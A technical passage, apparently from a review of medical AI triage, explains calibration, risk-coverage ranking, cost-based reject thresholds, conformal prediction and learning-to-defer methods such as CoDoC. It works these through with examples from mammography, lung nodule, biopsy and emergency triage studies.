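Many studies use methods that would not detect this. Sadib and colleagues, for example, calculated ECE with ten bands of equal width. The first band covers every risk from 0% to 10%, so it would contain the whole table, and the ECE would be exactly zero. The evaluator has to look at narrow bands around the threshold, with far more exams than in this table, because even if the stated risk of 0.1% were correct, chance alone would produce four or more cancers in 1,000 exams about 2% of the time.

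### Calibration and ranking

Triage depends first on ranking cases in the right order, which even a perfectly calibrated score can fail to do. If 0.6% of women had cancer, a system that gave every woman a risk of 0.6% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for triage, since it would offer no reason to clear one exam before another. Scores of 2% for every woman with cancer and 1% for every healthy woman would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 1.5% would separate the two groups without error.

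The corrections described above do little to improve how scores rank cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that a correction that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which cases a system keeps at any given coverage. In their experiments with three networks, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but barely changed accuracy on the cases kept. Deep ensembles improved that accuracy the most, because averaging several networks can change the order of the scores.

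Whether recalibration affects patients therefore depends on how the hospital defines its threshold. Recalibrating the scores changes nothing if the hospital clears the lowest-scoring 60% of exams, but it can change a great deal if the hospital clears exams with a risk below 0.2%. In the table, recalibration would raise the second row's stated risk to 0.4%, so the system would refer those 1,000 exams. Coverage would fall from 60% to 50%, and missed cancers would fall from five to one.

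The standard test of ranking is the risk-coverage curve. "Risk" here means the error rate, not the chance of disease. The evaluator sorts the cases from most to least confident, keeps the top share c, and calculates:

R(c) = errors among the cases kept ÷ number of cases kept

Repeating this for every c gives the curve, and the area under it (AURC) summarises the ranking. Lower values are better. In the skin-lesion study, the deep ensemble made errors on 7.4% of all images. When Koole and colleagues withheld the 20% of images it was least certain about, the error rate on the rest fell to 2.5%, so the withheld fifth contained nearly three quarters of the errors. Random withholding would have left the rate at 7.4%. With perfect ranking, there would have been no errors until coverage passed 92.6%.

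DropConnect switches off random connections between a network's units, and Flipout draws the network's weights at random from learned ranges. In their results for telling malignant from non-malignant lesions, better calibration did not always come with better ranking.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 91.1% | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.6% | 0.013 | 0.012 |
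| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| DropConnect | 92.7% | 0.057 | 0.014 |
| Flipout | 86.8% | 0.020 | 0.034 |

DropConnect had the worst calibration in the table but a better AURC than the single network. Flipout was better calibrated than the single network but had by far the worst AURC. Part of the difference in AURC comes from accuracy, since more errors raise the risk-coverage curve. But Flipout's confidence was also the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

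The ordinary curve counts a false alarm and a missed cancer as equal errors. It also makes a screening system look better than it is, as negative predictive value does, because cancer is rare among the people screened. For a system that reports only normal results, sorting exams by risk score and plotting the miss rate against coverage is more useful.

### Which methods held up in 2026

*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent medical comparison of confidence-scoring methods. It used over 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets and tested three networks on diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. No method was best in every case. Disagreement within an ensemble was worse than the plain softmax score at ranking errors in all nine combinations of disease and network. A training method designed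 to improve calibration produced the worst calibration for all three diseases.

The ensembles probably did poorly because Jebeli and colleagues, to save computing, trained only the final layer of each member, so the members shared the rest of the network and had little room to differ. Koole and colleagues trained five full networks and ranked cases by the entropy of the averaged prediction. Their ensemble had the best calibration and the best ranking on the malignancy question. Sadib and colleagues also trained full ensembles, and found that the averaged softmax score ranked errors better than the disagreement formula did. Ensembles seem to help mostly by averaging the answers, and less by measuring how far they differ.

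Test-time augmentation gave the most erratic results. It scores several slightly altered copies of an image, such as cropped or flipped ones, and averages the scores. Jebeli and colleagues calculated the share of photographs one network could keep with an error rate of 5%. Augmentation raised that share from 4.7% with plain softmax to 57.3% on macular degeneration, and from 43.7% to 60.8% on glaucoma. On diabetic retinopathy it made the ranking worse, and no method got any of the three networks above 6.0%. A purpose-built product would probably do better, since only the last layer of these networks was trained on eye disease.

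*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and reports that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at finding errors. A good approach for a developer is to start with a recalibrated softmax score, averaged over several full networks if the budget allows, and adopt a more complicated score only if it gives a better curve on the disease in question.

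### A simulated triage of lung nodules

*Adaptive geometric-attention network for two-stage lung nodule segmentation and malignancy classification* (Sufyan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example of turning such scores into action tiers. The system estimates the probability that a lung nodule, a small growth visible on a CT scan, is malignant. It combines an ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout and measures uncertainty by the variance of its repeated predictions. The researchers then sorted the cases in a public test set into zones.

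| Zone | Condition | Share of cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept as benign without a radiologist | Probability below 15% and variance below 0.05 | 38.8% | 96.7% |
| Radiologist review | Cases in between | 41.7% | 85.4% |
| Priority referral | Probability above 70% or variance above 0.20 | 19.5% | 91.2% |

Sufyan and colleagues report that this would reduce radiologists' workload by 38.8% and cut the false-negative rate from 5.7% to 2.8%. They give a figure of 0.3% for missed malignancies in the first zone but don't say what it is a percentage of.

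That figure is hard to reconcile with the table. Every case in the first zone gets a benign result, so every error there is a missed malignancy. An accuracy of 96.7% means 3.3% of the accepted cases were malignant. These missed malignancies make up about 1.3% of all cases and a higher percentage of the malignant ones.

The sample is also small. The test set had 103 scans, so if each scan counted as one case, the first zone's 38.8% would be 40 cases. Even with no errors in those 40, the true error rate could still be about 7%.

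The variance condition adds less protection than it appears to. The variance of a set of probabilities cannot exceed p × (1 − p), where p is their average. At an average of 5%, the maximum is 0.0475, so a nodule that scores 5% or less always meets the condition, however much the predictions differ. The condition can change the outcome only for nodules that score between about 5% and 15%.

As in Leibig and colleagues' simulation, no radiologist read the reduced caseload, so the fall in false negatives is hypothetical. The malignancy labels in this dataset come from radiologists' ratings of the scans, so if all of them misjudged a nodule and the AI made the same mistake, its answer would count as correct. The dataset also cannot show how many nodules would qualify for the first zone in an ordinary clinic, where the mix of patients is different.

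Sufyan and colleagues tested their zones on scans from the same collection that supplied the training data. Sadib and colleagues also applied their thyroid system, with its thresholds unchanged, to a second public dataset. The system's ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190, and the share of images it referred to a radiologist rose from 31% to 84%.

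## Choosing the thresholds by cost and by statistical guarantee

Even with a perfectly calibrated score, someone has to decide how low a patient's risk must be before the software may report the case alone. A hospital can weigh the harm of a missed disease against the burden of a review. Or it can set the maximum share of diseased patients the software may miss, and look for a threshold that stays within that limit.

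### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer, an idea now known as the reject option. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey the methods that followed. In the simplest version, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a referral costs c. If the most likely answer has probability p_max, acting on it has an expected cost of 1 − p_max, so the program should act only if:

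1 − p_max < c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule for two answers as three bands. The program reports "normal" if the probability of disease is below c, reports "disease" if it is above 1 − c, and refers everything in between, where c is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. If a referral costs a fifth as much as an error, the thresholds are 20% and 80%. If it costs at least half as much, referring never lowers the expected cost, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows c to vary from case to case, as it might if reviews cost more at night.

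The program's correct action depends only on which side of each threshold p is on. If the upper threshold is 80%, the correct action is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. A calibration error therefore does harm only when it moves a case across a threshold.

Chow's rule deals with ambiguous cases. Hendrickx and colleagues treat unfamiliar ones as a separate reason to refer, and these need their own check.

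### The cost of clearing a case

A missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm, so a screening programme needs a version of the rule with unequal costs. Let p be the probability of disease, M the cost of a missed disease and R the cost of a review. Clearing the case has an expected cost of p × M. If reviewers never miss anything, a review costs R, and the software should clear the case if:

p < R ÷ M

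Real reviewers miss a fraction m of the disease they look for. The expected cost of a review is then R + p × m × M, and the condition becomes:

p < R ÷ ((1 − m) × M)

If a review costs 1 unit and a missed cancer costs 2,000, the threshold with perfect reviewers is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. With m at 0.13, roughly the average radiologist's miss rate in Leibig and colleagues' data, the threshold rises to about 0.00057, or 1 in 1,740. It rises because a review is worth less when the radiologist may also miss the cancer.

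The m in the formula should be the miss rate on cancers that the AI scores as low risk, which could be well above 13%. If m were 62.6%, the median human error rate given earlier for lesions that an AI failed to locate, the threshold would be 0.0013. Under this formula, the AI can clear more exams as human readers miss more cancers, but a programme whose readers miss many might do better to improve their reading.

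M ÷ R is the number of reviews the programme would accept to catch one more cancer, if reviewers were perfect. At the 39 seconds that German radiologists spent on exams tagged as normal, 2,000 reviews take about 22 hours. R also has to include the false alarms from reviews. The average radiologist in Leibig and colleagues' data wrongly suspected cancer in 6.6% of healthy women. Even at a tenth of that rate, 2,000 reviews would produce about 13 false alarms.

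This assumes that the stated risk is correct. Suppose the true risk is three times as high. An exam just below the 0.0005 threshold then has a true risk of 0.0015, and clearing it has an expected cost of 3, compared with 1 for a review by a perfect reader. The hospital is in effect treating a missed cancer as equal to 667 reviews instead of 2,000. If it clears 1,000 exams with a stated risk of 0.0004, it expects to miss 0.4 cancers, at a cost of 800, and to save 1,000 on reviews. On average, it misses 1.2, at a cost of 2,400. To correct for this, it would have to lower the threshold on the stated risk to 0.00017.

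*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were substantially wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* found that clinical models can give low uncertainty to wrong answers, particularly on conditions rare in the training data. Withholding the cases a model marks as uncertain could then worsen performance on the rest.

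### Separate thresholds for ruling out and ruling in

Reporting disease without a review has its own cost. If F is the cost of a false alarm that nobody checks, the expected cost of reporting disease is (1 − p) × F, and the software should do so only if:

p > 1 − R ÷ F

With F at 20 units, the threshold for ruling disease in is 0.95, while the threshold for ruling it out is still about 0.0005. The first depends on the harm of false alarms and the second on the harm of missed disease, so the first need not be as close to 1 as the second is to 0.

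A single confidence threshold for both answers can be dangerous. A system that acted whenever it was at least 99% confident would clear every exam with a risk below 1%, which is 20 times the threshold derived above. The average woman at screening has a risk of about 0.6%, so the system could clear her without analyzing her mammogram.

Leibig and colleagues' scheme uses an upper and a lower threshold, but a product that never reports cancer by itself needs only the lower one to decide which exams to clear.

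### Who should set the costs

Nobody can look up the right value of M. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that these costs are usually unknown in practice and describes a method that minimises cost while keeping referrals below a fixed share of cases. Such limits are common in health care, where staff time is short, but they also implicitly assign a weight to missed disease, even if nobody has discussed it.

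*Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* gives an example from municipal health checks in Akita, Japan. In a typical group of 800 people, about 230 have mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that can precede dementia. Most participating municipalities can afford 300 to 350 follow-up assessments.

| Threshold | Referrals | Cases found | Cases missed |
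|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the available staff | 310 | 137 | 90 |
| Finds about 90% of cases | 600 | 203 | 24 |

The lower threshold would require 290 more assessments and find 66 more people, or between four and five assessments for each additional person. An assessment takes about 20 minutes, so by staying within their budgets, the municipalities are choosing not to spend about an hour and a half of staff time to find one more case. According to the study, the 40% miss rate is acceptable only if the checks take place every year, so that staff can catch missed cases the next time.

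The right penalties for errors also vary between places. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, scores the models under three sets of penalties. One penalizes missed emergencies extremely heavily, for areas where hospitals have room for more patients. Another heavily penalizes unnecessary referrals, for areas where hospitals are nearly full, and the third lies between them. In *A cost-sensitive multiclass machine learning framework for postoperative neurosurgical triage (Neuro-TACTIC)*, a single setting controls how much weight harm to patients gets relative to use of resources. When the weight on harm is lowest, the model sends almost everyone to an ordinary ward after surgery. As the weight increases, it sends more patients to intermediate care and then to intensive care.

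A system has an implied cost ratio between its errors even if its designers never chose one. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) infers this ratio from the risk at which a model starts telling patients to seek emergency care. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the model should recommend emergency care whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. A threshold of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad.

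A screening programme is better suited than the product's developer to decide how many extra exams are worth reading to find one more cancer, because the programme pays for the reading and is accountable for missed cancers. Patients should take part in the decision because they bear the harm. The developer can measure how many cancers each threshold would miss, but it has no special insight into this trade-off and has a commercial interest in clearing more exams. The programme and patients can also debate "We will read 2,000 more exams to find one more cancer" much more easily than "the threshold is 0.0005".

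Since people will disagree about the ratio, a developer should report results for a range of values. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes a way to compare systems when the costs and the prevalence of disease are uncertain.

### Cost-aware referral in emergency triage

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency. Under-triage, which means rating a patient's condition as less urgent than it is, can delay treatment, while over-triage mostly wastes resources. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns one of five urgency levels using details such as blood pressure, pulse and the patient's main complaint. The system gives each patient a confidence score and refers anyone whose score is below a threshold.

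The confidence score takes into account how much information is missing and whether the measurements and the written complaint point to the same level. During training, the system pays a penalty for each level by which it misjudges a patient, and a larger one if the error is under-triage. It learns to give low confidence to patients for whom a costly mistake is likely. Qiang and colleagues varied the ratio between the two penalties on records from 418,100 emergency visits, a fifth of which they kept for testing. With no referrals, the results were:

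| Cost of under-triage relative to over-triage | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

They chose a training ratio of 3 as a practical compromise between accuracy and safety. Raising it to 5 would under-triage 16 fewer patients per 1,000 and over-triage 34 more, or about two more over-triaged patients for each one spared under-triage. If all errors of the same type count equally, anyone who thinks under-triage is three times as bad as over-triage should therefore prefer 5. The training ratio is a parameter to tune, and its best value need not equal the ratio of the actual harms.

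At 80% coverage, the system still under-triaged 4.7% of the patients it handled, or about one in 21, compared with 9.6% at full coverage. The fifth of patients it referred therefore included about 60% of those it would have under-triaged at full coverage. Ranking patients by the plain probability of the chosen level gave an average penalty of 0.315 at 80% coverage. Ranking them by expected penalty lowered this to 0.239, which was most of the improvement, and using the full confidence score lowered it to 0.208. These results come from past records.

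Kwon and Kim's *Conformal selective prediction with cost aware deferral for safe clinical triage under distribution shift* (2026) concerns tasks such as the early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, describes a simpler procedure. The developer calibrates the probabilities, then selects the single referral threshold with the lowest total cost on held-out patients. A missed case is assigned a far higher cost than a false alarm or a referral. At 80% coverage, the error rate on the retained cases fell by 49.6%. On patients from a different period, the expected cost rose by 25.1%.

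### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction limits the error rate without requiring calibrated probabilities. It gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and it makes the set large enough to contain the right answer in, for example, 99% of cases. The common version, split conformal prediction, would work as follows for mammograms:

1. The developer trains the network and then leaves it unchanged.
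2. The developer runs it on n held-out exams with known diagnoses. Each exam gets a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the truth surprised the network.
3. The developer chooses a tolerated error rate α, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This score is the cut-off q.
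4. For a new exam, the software considers each answer in turn and includes it in the set if 1 minus its probability is no higher than q.

With 999 held-out exams and an α of 1%, k is 990. If the 990th score is 0.7, any answer with a probability of at least 30% goes into the set. An exam with a 5% risk of cancer then gets a set containing only "normal", and one with a 40% risk gets a set with both answers.

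The guarantee assumes that the new exam comes from the same source as the held-out ones. Its score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set contains the right answer. Papers on the method call this percentage "coverage", but it is not the share of cases that the AI handles alone.

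Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, describe how to turn the sets into action tiers. The software clears a patient if the set contains only "normal", flags the patient if it contains only "disease", and refers the patient if it contains both or neither. With more than two possible answers, a set can also narrow the options for the clinician. Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, applied the method to 560,486 adult emergency visits to predict where patients would go next.

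### Calibrating on diseased patients alone

At a prevalence of 0.6%, a program that answers "normal" for everyone meets a 99% guarantee and misses every cancer.

Sorting the scores does not prevent this. Among the 999 held-out exams, about six show cancer. If the network gives all six a risk near zero, their nonconformity scores are near 1 and they fill the last six positions. The cut-off is in position 990, so a healthy woman's exam determines it, and the six cancers have no influence. Li and colleagues give the general formula for prevalence π:

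share of diseased patients whose set includes "disease" ≥ 1 − α ÷ π

With α at 0.01 and π at 0.006, the right-hand side is negative, so the guarantee gives women with cancer no protection. For the guarantee to ensure that the system clears no more than 3% of cancers, the developer would have to set α at 0.00018.

A better solution is to calibrate on the diseased cases alone. The developer takes n₁ held-out exams with cancer, sorts them by risk score from lowest to highest, and finds position j:

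j = α × (n₁ + 1), rounded down

The software clears only exams that score below the cancer with the jth-lowest score. With 199 cancers and a limit of 3%, j is 6. Five of the 199 cancers score below the sixth, and a new cancer has a 6 in 200 chance of doing so, which is exactly the limit. Only the order of the scores matters, so recalibrating them without changing that order would not affect which exams the software clears.

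This requires enough cancers, because if α × (n₁ + 1) is less than 1, there is no position j and the software can clear nobody. A 3% limit requires at least 33 cancers, and a 1% limit requires at least 99, or about 16,500 screening exams. With the minimum number, the threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring cancer, so one odd or mislabelled exam could eliminate most of the coverage.

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of calibration using a model that predicted which lung cancer patients would die within two years. They had 123 patients, 28 of whom died, and set α at 10%. They split the data at random 200 times, each time using 31 patients to adjust the model's scores to the local death rate, 31 to set the cut-off and 61 to test it.

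When calibrated on all patients together, the system sent 42.5% to review, and its sets contained the right answer 91% of the time, as guaranteed. But it cleared 39% of the patients who died. When calibrated on each outcome separately, it cleared only 1.7% of the patients who died but sent 95.6% of all patients to review. A 10% limit requires at least nine deaths in the calibration group, and the groups averaged seven, so in most splits the system could not clear anyone. With 61 patients for calibration, it still sent 85% to review.

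Choosing α, the limit on the miss rate, still requires weighing missed cancers against saved reviews. Suppose a programme examines 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and a 3% limit lets the software clear 6,000 exams. The software would miss 1.8 cancers on average, and radiologists with a miss rate of 13% would have found about 1.6 of those. Saving the 6,000 reviews is therefore worthwhile only if the programme considers a missed cancer equivalent to fewer than about 3,800 reviews.

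### Limits on other kinds of error

Conformal risk control extends the method to errors of unequal seriousness. The developer gives each possible error a loss, with a maximum of B, and chooses the highest clearing threshold that satisfies:

(total loss on the calibration cases + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, provided that lowering the threshold never increases the loss. If every missed cancer has a loss of 1, this gives the same result as before, with five misses allowed among 199 cancers at a 3% limit. A developer could also give a missed invasive cancer a loss of 1 and a missed cancer that has not yet spread into surrounding tissue a loss of 0.5. The total loss allowed would still be 5, which could mean missing three invasive cancers and four of the others.

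Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, use two thresholds to sort scans into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups, and choose the thresholds to limit errors among the patients in each group. For each candidate threshold, their method counts the errors on local calibration scans and calculates a cautious upper bound on the true error rate. It then picks a threshold at which that bound is acceptable.

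One method, which sorts scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups, was tested on head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, using 3,000 scans for calibration. The targets were for at least 90% of the high-risk group to have a serious abnormality and at least 95% of the low-risk group not to have one. Compared with a single threshold that also made 95% of negative results correct, the method cut false positives from 233 to 8 and left 14% of scans in the uncertain group.

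These results are useful for deciding which scans radiologists should read first, the main use the researchers propose. They don't show that the low-risk scans can go unread. The guarantee for that group is on negative predictive value, which allows up to 1 in 20 of its patients to have a serious abnormality and sets no limit on the miss rate.

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* presents StratCP, which also limits the share of errors among the cases the AI acts on. For referred cases, StratCP gives the clinician a set of possible diagnoses, calibrated separately so that it has its own statistical guarantee.

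### The prostate biopsy study

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues tested separate calibration for cancer and benign tissue on biopsies from a Swedish screening trial (*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, 2022). They calibrated the system on 837 biopsies, 366 of which contained cancer, and set the confidence level at 99.9%.

On 794 other biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the AI made 14 errors when it had to classify every biopsy. With conformal prediction, it referred 175 biopsies (22%) and made one error, classifying a cancer as benign. It correctly classified 72% of the benign biopsies and 86% of the cancers without referral.

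The calibration set was too small to support the 99.9% guarantee, which requires at least 999 cancers. As Olsson and colleagues describe the calculation, the system could rule out cancer in any biopsy that scored lower than all 366 calibration cancers. A new cancer has a 1 in 367 chance of scoring that low, which corresponds to a guarantee of about 99.7%. The observed rate of one miss among 354 cancers fits that figure, although a single miss is weak evidence. The 837 biopsies also came from only 123 men, and biopsies from the same man tend to be alike, so they carry less information than 837 independent ones.

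The researchers also collected 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, such as rare types of cancer and harmless changes that resemble cancer. Without conformal prediction, the AI got 44 of them wrong (25%). With it, the AI referred 143 (80%) and got three of the remaining 36 wrong (about 8%). On the ordinary biopsies, it was wrong on one of 619.

### Which patients the guarantee covers

A conformal guarantee is an average over many patients like those in the calibration set, so it does not give the chance of error for a particular patient. Suppose that 5% of cancers show up poorly on mammograms. A system could clear 41% of those cancers and 1% of all others and still meet a 3% limit on the share of cancers cleared. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) reports a case in which prediction sets contained the right answer for 90% of patients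 overall but only 82% of one subgroup.

The guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets a hospital might collect. With 199 cancers and a 3% limit, the threshold's true miss rate would usually be between about 1% and 6%. A hospital that wants to be 95% sure of staying below 3% could use a cautious upper estimate of the miss rate, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do. It could then let only one of the 199 cancers fall below the threshold instead of five, so the software would clear fewer exams.

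The guarantee may not hold at a new hospital. When Olsson and colleagues used a different scanner or biopsies from other laboratories, the error rate exceeded the promised limit. They needed only 49 biopsies to detect the problem with the new scanner, and 10 and 12 for two sets from outside laboratories. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, tested four conformal methods, including conformal risk control, on patients from another source. The target was 95%, and the best result was about 85%.

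The calibration diagnoses have to be right as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues took theirs from radiologists' reports, then tested the thresholds on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled. The target was for 95% of low-risk results to be correct, but only 87% to 94% were, depending on the version of the method. They attribute the shortfall to abnormalities that the reports had missed. Similarly, a mammography system calibrated only on cancers that radiologists found at screening has no guarantee for the cancers they overlooked.

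A hospital can restore the guarantee by calibrating on its own patients, but this is slow when the disease is rare. A site that screens 10,000 women a year would need about 20 months to collect the 99 cancers required for a 1% limit. To include interval cancers, it would have to wait until the next screening round for them to appear.

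## Referring cases by comparing the AI with the clinician

The cost formula for clearing a case used a single clinician miss rate, m, for all cases. But clinicians find some cases harder than others, and the cases that are hard for them may not be the ones that are hard for the AI. Referring a case improves accuracy only if the clinician is more likely than the AI to get that case right.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates this with melanomas that lack pigment. Under Chow's rule, a model that often gets them wrong should refer them to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient may be better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper instead proposes learning to defer, in which a system learns from past cases both how to diagnose and when to leave the diagnosis to someone else.

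### Training the classifier and the referral rule together

In learning to defer, each training case comes with the true diagnosis and a clinician's answer. The system pays for its own error if it keeps the case and for the clinician's error if it refers it:

total loss = Σ [(1 − s_i) × AI's loss on case i + s_i × (clinician's loss on case i + γ)]

Here s_i is 1 for a referred case and 0 otherwise, and γ is an optional penalty for using the clinician's time. If the clinician's loss were the same on every case, each referral would add a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule.

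Madras and colleagues tested the idea on health insurance records with a simulated doctor, whose answers they flipped 30% of the time for male patients. The trained system referred women more often than men. The best combinations of model and doctor outperformed either alone, even though the doctor was less accurate overall than the model. Thresholds on the model's score could not have achieved this, because the score alone doesn't show which patients the doctor judges badly.

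Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a loss that a standard neural network can minimise. They add one output, "refer", to the possible diagnoses and apply softmax to all of them:

loss = −log(p_correct) − [1 if the clinician was right, otherwise 0] × log(p_refer)

If e is the clinician's chance of being right on a case, the ideal network gives "refer" a value of e ÷ (1 + e) and each diagnosis a value of its true probability ÷ (1 + e). Suppose an X-ray has a 90% chance of being normal. If the clinician is right 95% of the time on such images, "refer" gets 0.49 and "normal" gets 0.46, so the system refers the case. If the clinician is right only 80% of the time, "refer" gets 0.44 and "normal" gets 0.50, so the system diagnoses the X-ray as normal.

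Training both parts together lets a network of limited capacity concentrate on the cases the clinician handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was always right about chest X-rays showing support devices, such as tubes, and right 70% of the time about the rest. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a diseased patient gets a higher score than a healthy one. Joint training raised the best AUROC by 0.016 to 0.043 on five findings, compared with training separate models of the AI's and the expert's reliability. A third system, which referred by the AI's confidence alone, never referred an X-ray it had classified as negative. Because the findings were rare, the network gave its negative classifications very high confidence, so the expert never saw the X-rays on which it had missed a finding.

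*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) also reduced referrals by adding an estimate of the model's uncertainty. For fluid around the lungs, referrals fell from 69% to 36% of patients at the same F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct.

Joint training has a practical drawback for hospitals because it changes the diagnostic model, and certified products usually arrive locked. A network that has specialised in the clinician's weak areas may also be a poor backup when no clinician is available.

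### CoDoC, a referral rule for a finished product

CoDoC, developed at Google, leaves the diagnostic AI untouched and learns only when to use its answer. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe the method, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects past cases with three items for each: the AI's score, the clinician's reading and the true outcome. CoDoC needs no images.
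2. For diseased and healthy patients separately, the software estimates how often each score occurs together with a positive or a negative reading. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores.
3. The developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, which leaves 1 − λ for specificity.
4. The software calculates the advantage of referring at each score. Where it is positive, the clinician decides. Elsewhere, the AI's answer stands.

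Below the AI's own cut-off for disease, where it would report "normal", the advantage at score z comes to:

advantage(z) = λ × a(z) − (1 − λ) × b(z)

Here a(z) is the share of diseased patients who have that score and whom the clinician catches, and b(z) is the share of healthy patients who have that score and whom the clinician wrongly flags. Above the cut-off, the gain comes from healthy patients the clinician clears, and the loss comes from diseased patients the clinician misses.

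The resulting referral zone does not have to be centred on 50%. In this invented example, an AI with a cut-off of 50% scores 1,000 patients, and all errors count equally.

| AI's score | Patients | Diseased | AI's answer | AI's errors | Clinician's errors | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 500 | 20 | Normal | 20 | 30 | AI |
| 10–30% | 100 | 20 | Normal | 20 | 8 | Clinician |
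| 30–50% | 100 | 40 | Normal | 40 | 22 | Clinician |
| 50–70% | 100 | 60 | Disease | 40 | 48 | AI |
| 70–100% | 200 | 170 | Disease | 30 | 36 | AI |

The AI alone makes 150 errors and the clinician alone makes 144. Referring patients with scores from 10% to 50% to the clinician reduces the total to 120. Referring the 200 patients with scores nearest to 50%, from 30% to 70%, takes the same amount of work but leaves 140 errors.

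The zone also depends on the weight given to each type of error. Suppose the clinician's 30 errors in the lowest band are 5 missed patients and 25 false alarms. If a missed patient counts as much as three false alarms, the weighted total of errors in that band is 60 for the AI and 40 for the clinician, so the band should go to the clinician too.

Comparing the AI with the clinician doesn't set a minimum standard of accuracy. In the 50–70% band, the AI gets the case because the clinician is even less accurate, yet 40 of the AI's 100 answers are wrong. No hospital should let software report those cases alone. The patients need another test or a specialist, so a comparative rule also needs an absolute limit on the AI's errors.

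### CoDoC on mammograms and chest X-rays

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past cases. The UK test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. Each pair of figures in the table is sensitivity and specificity in per cent.

| Test set and referral route | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, double reading, tuned for specificity | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
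| UK, double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 |
| UK, one reader, tuned for specificity | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| US community centre, one reader, tuned for specificity | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 50.0 / 91.2 |
| New York University, one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |

The first row shows the best result for safety, since CoDoC beat double reading on both measures while cutting readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) and the preprint's abstract both report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the preprint's specificities imply a reduction of about 21%.

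In the second row, CoDoC found about 14 more cancers than double reading but raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. They also describe the system in the third row as more accurate than double reading while needing only 15% of one reader's workload. But its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, which means it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. A five-point margin is too generous for a programme that wants to be sure it isn't missing more cancers.

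The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, where the chest X-ray would decide who needs a sputum test. CoDoC raised the specificity of three commercial AI products by 1.7 to 5.0 points at similar sensitivity, with radiologists reading roughly one X-ray in three or four. It did not significantly improve on the two best products. The researchers then allowed it up to ten separate referral zones and fitted the zones to the test answers. Even with this advantage, it barely improved on the two products, so no referral rule based only on their scores could have helped much. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying radiologists to review referrals.

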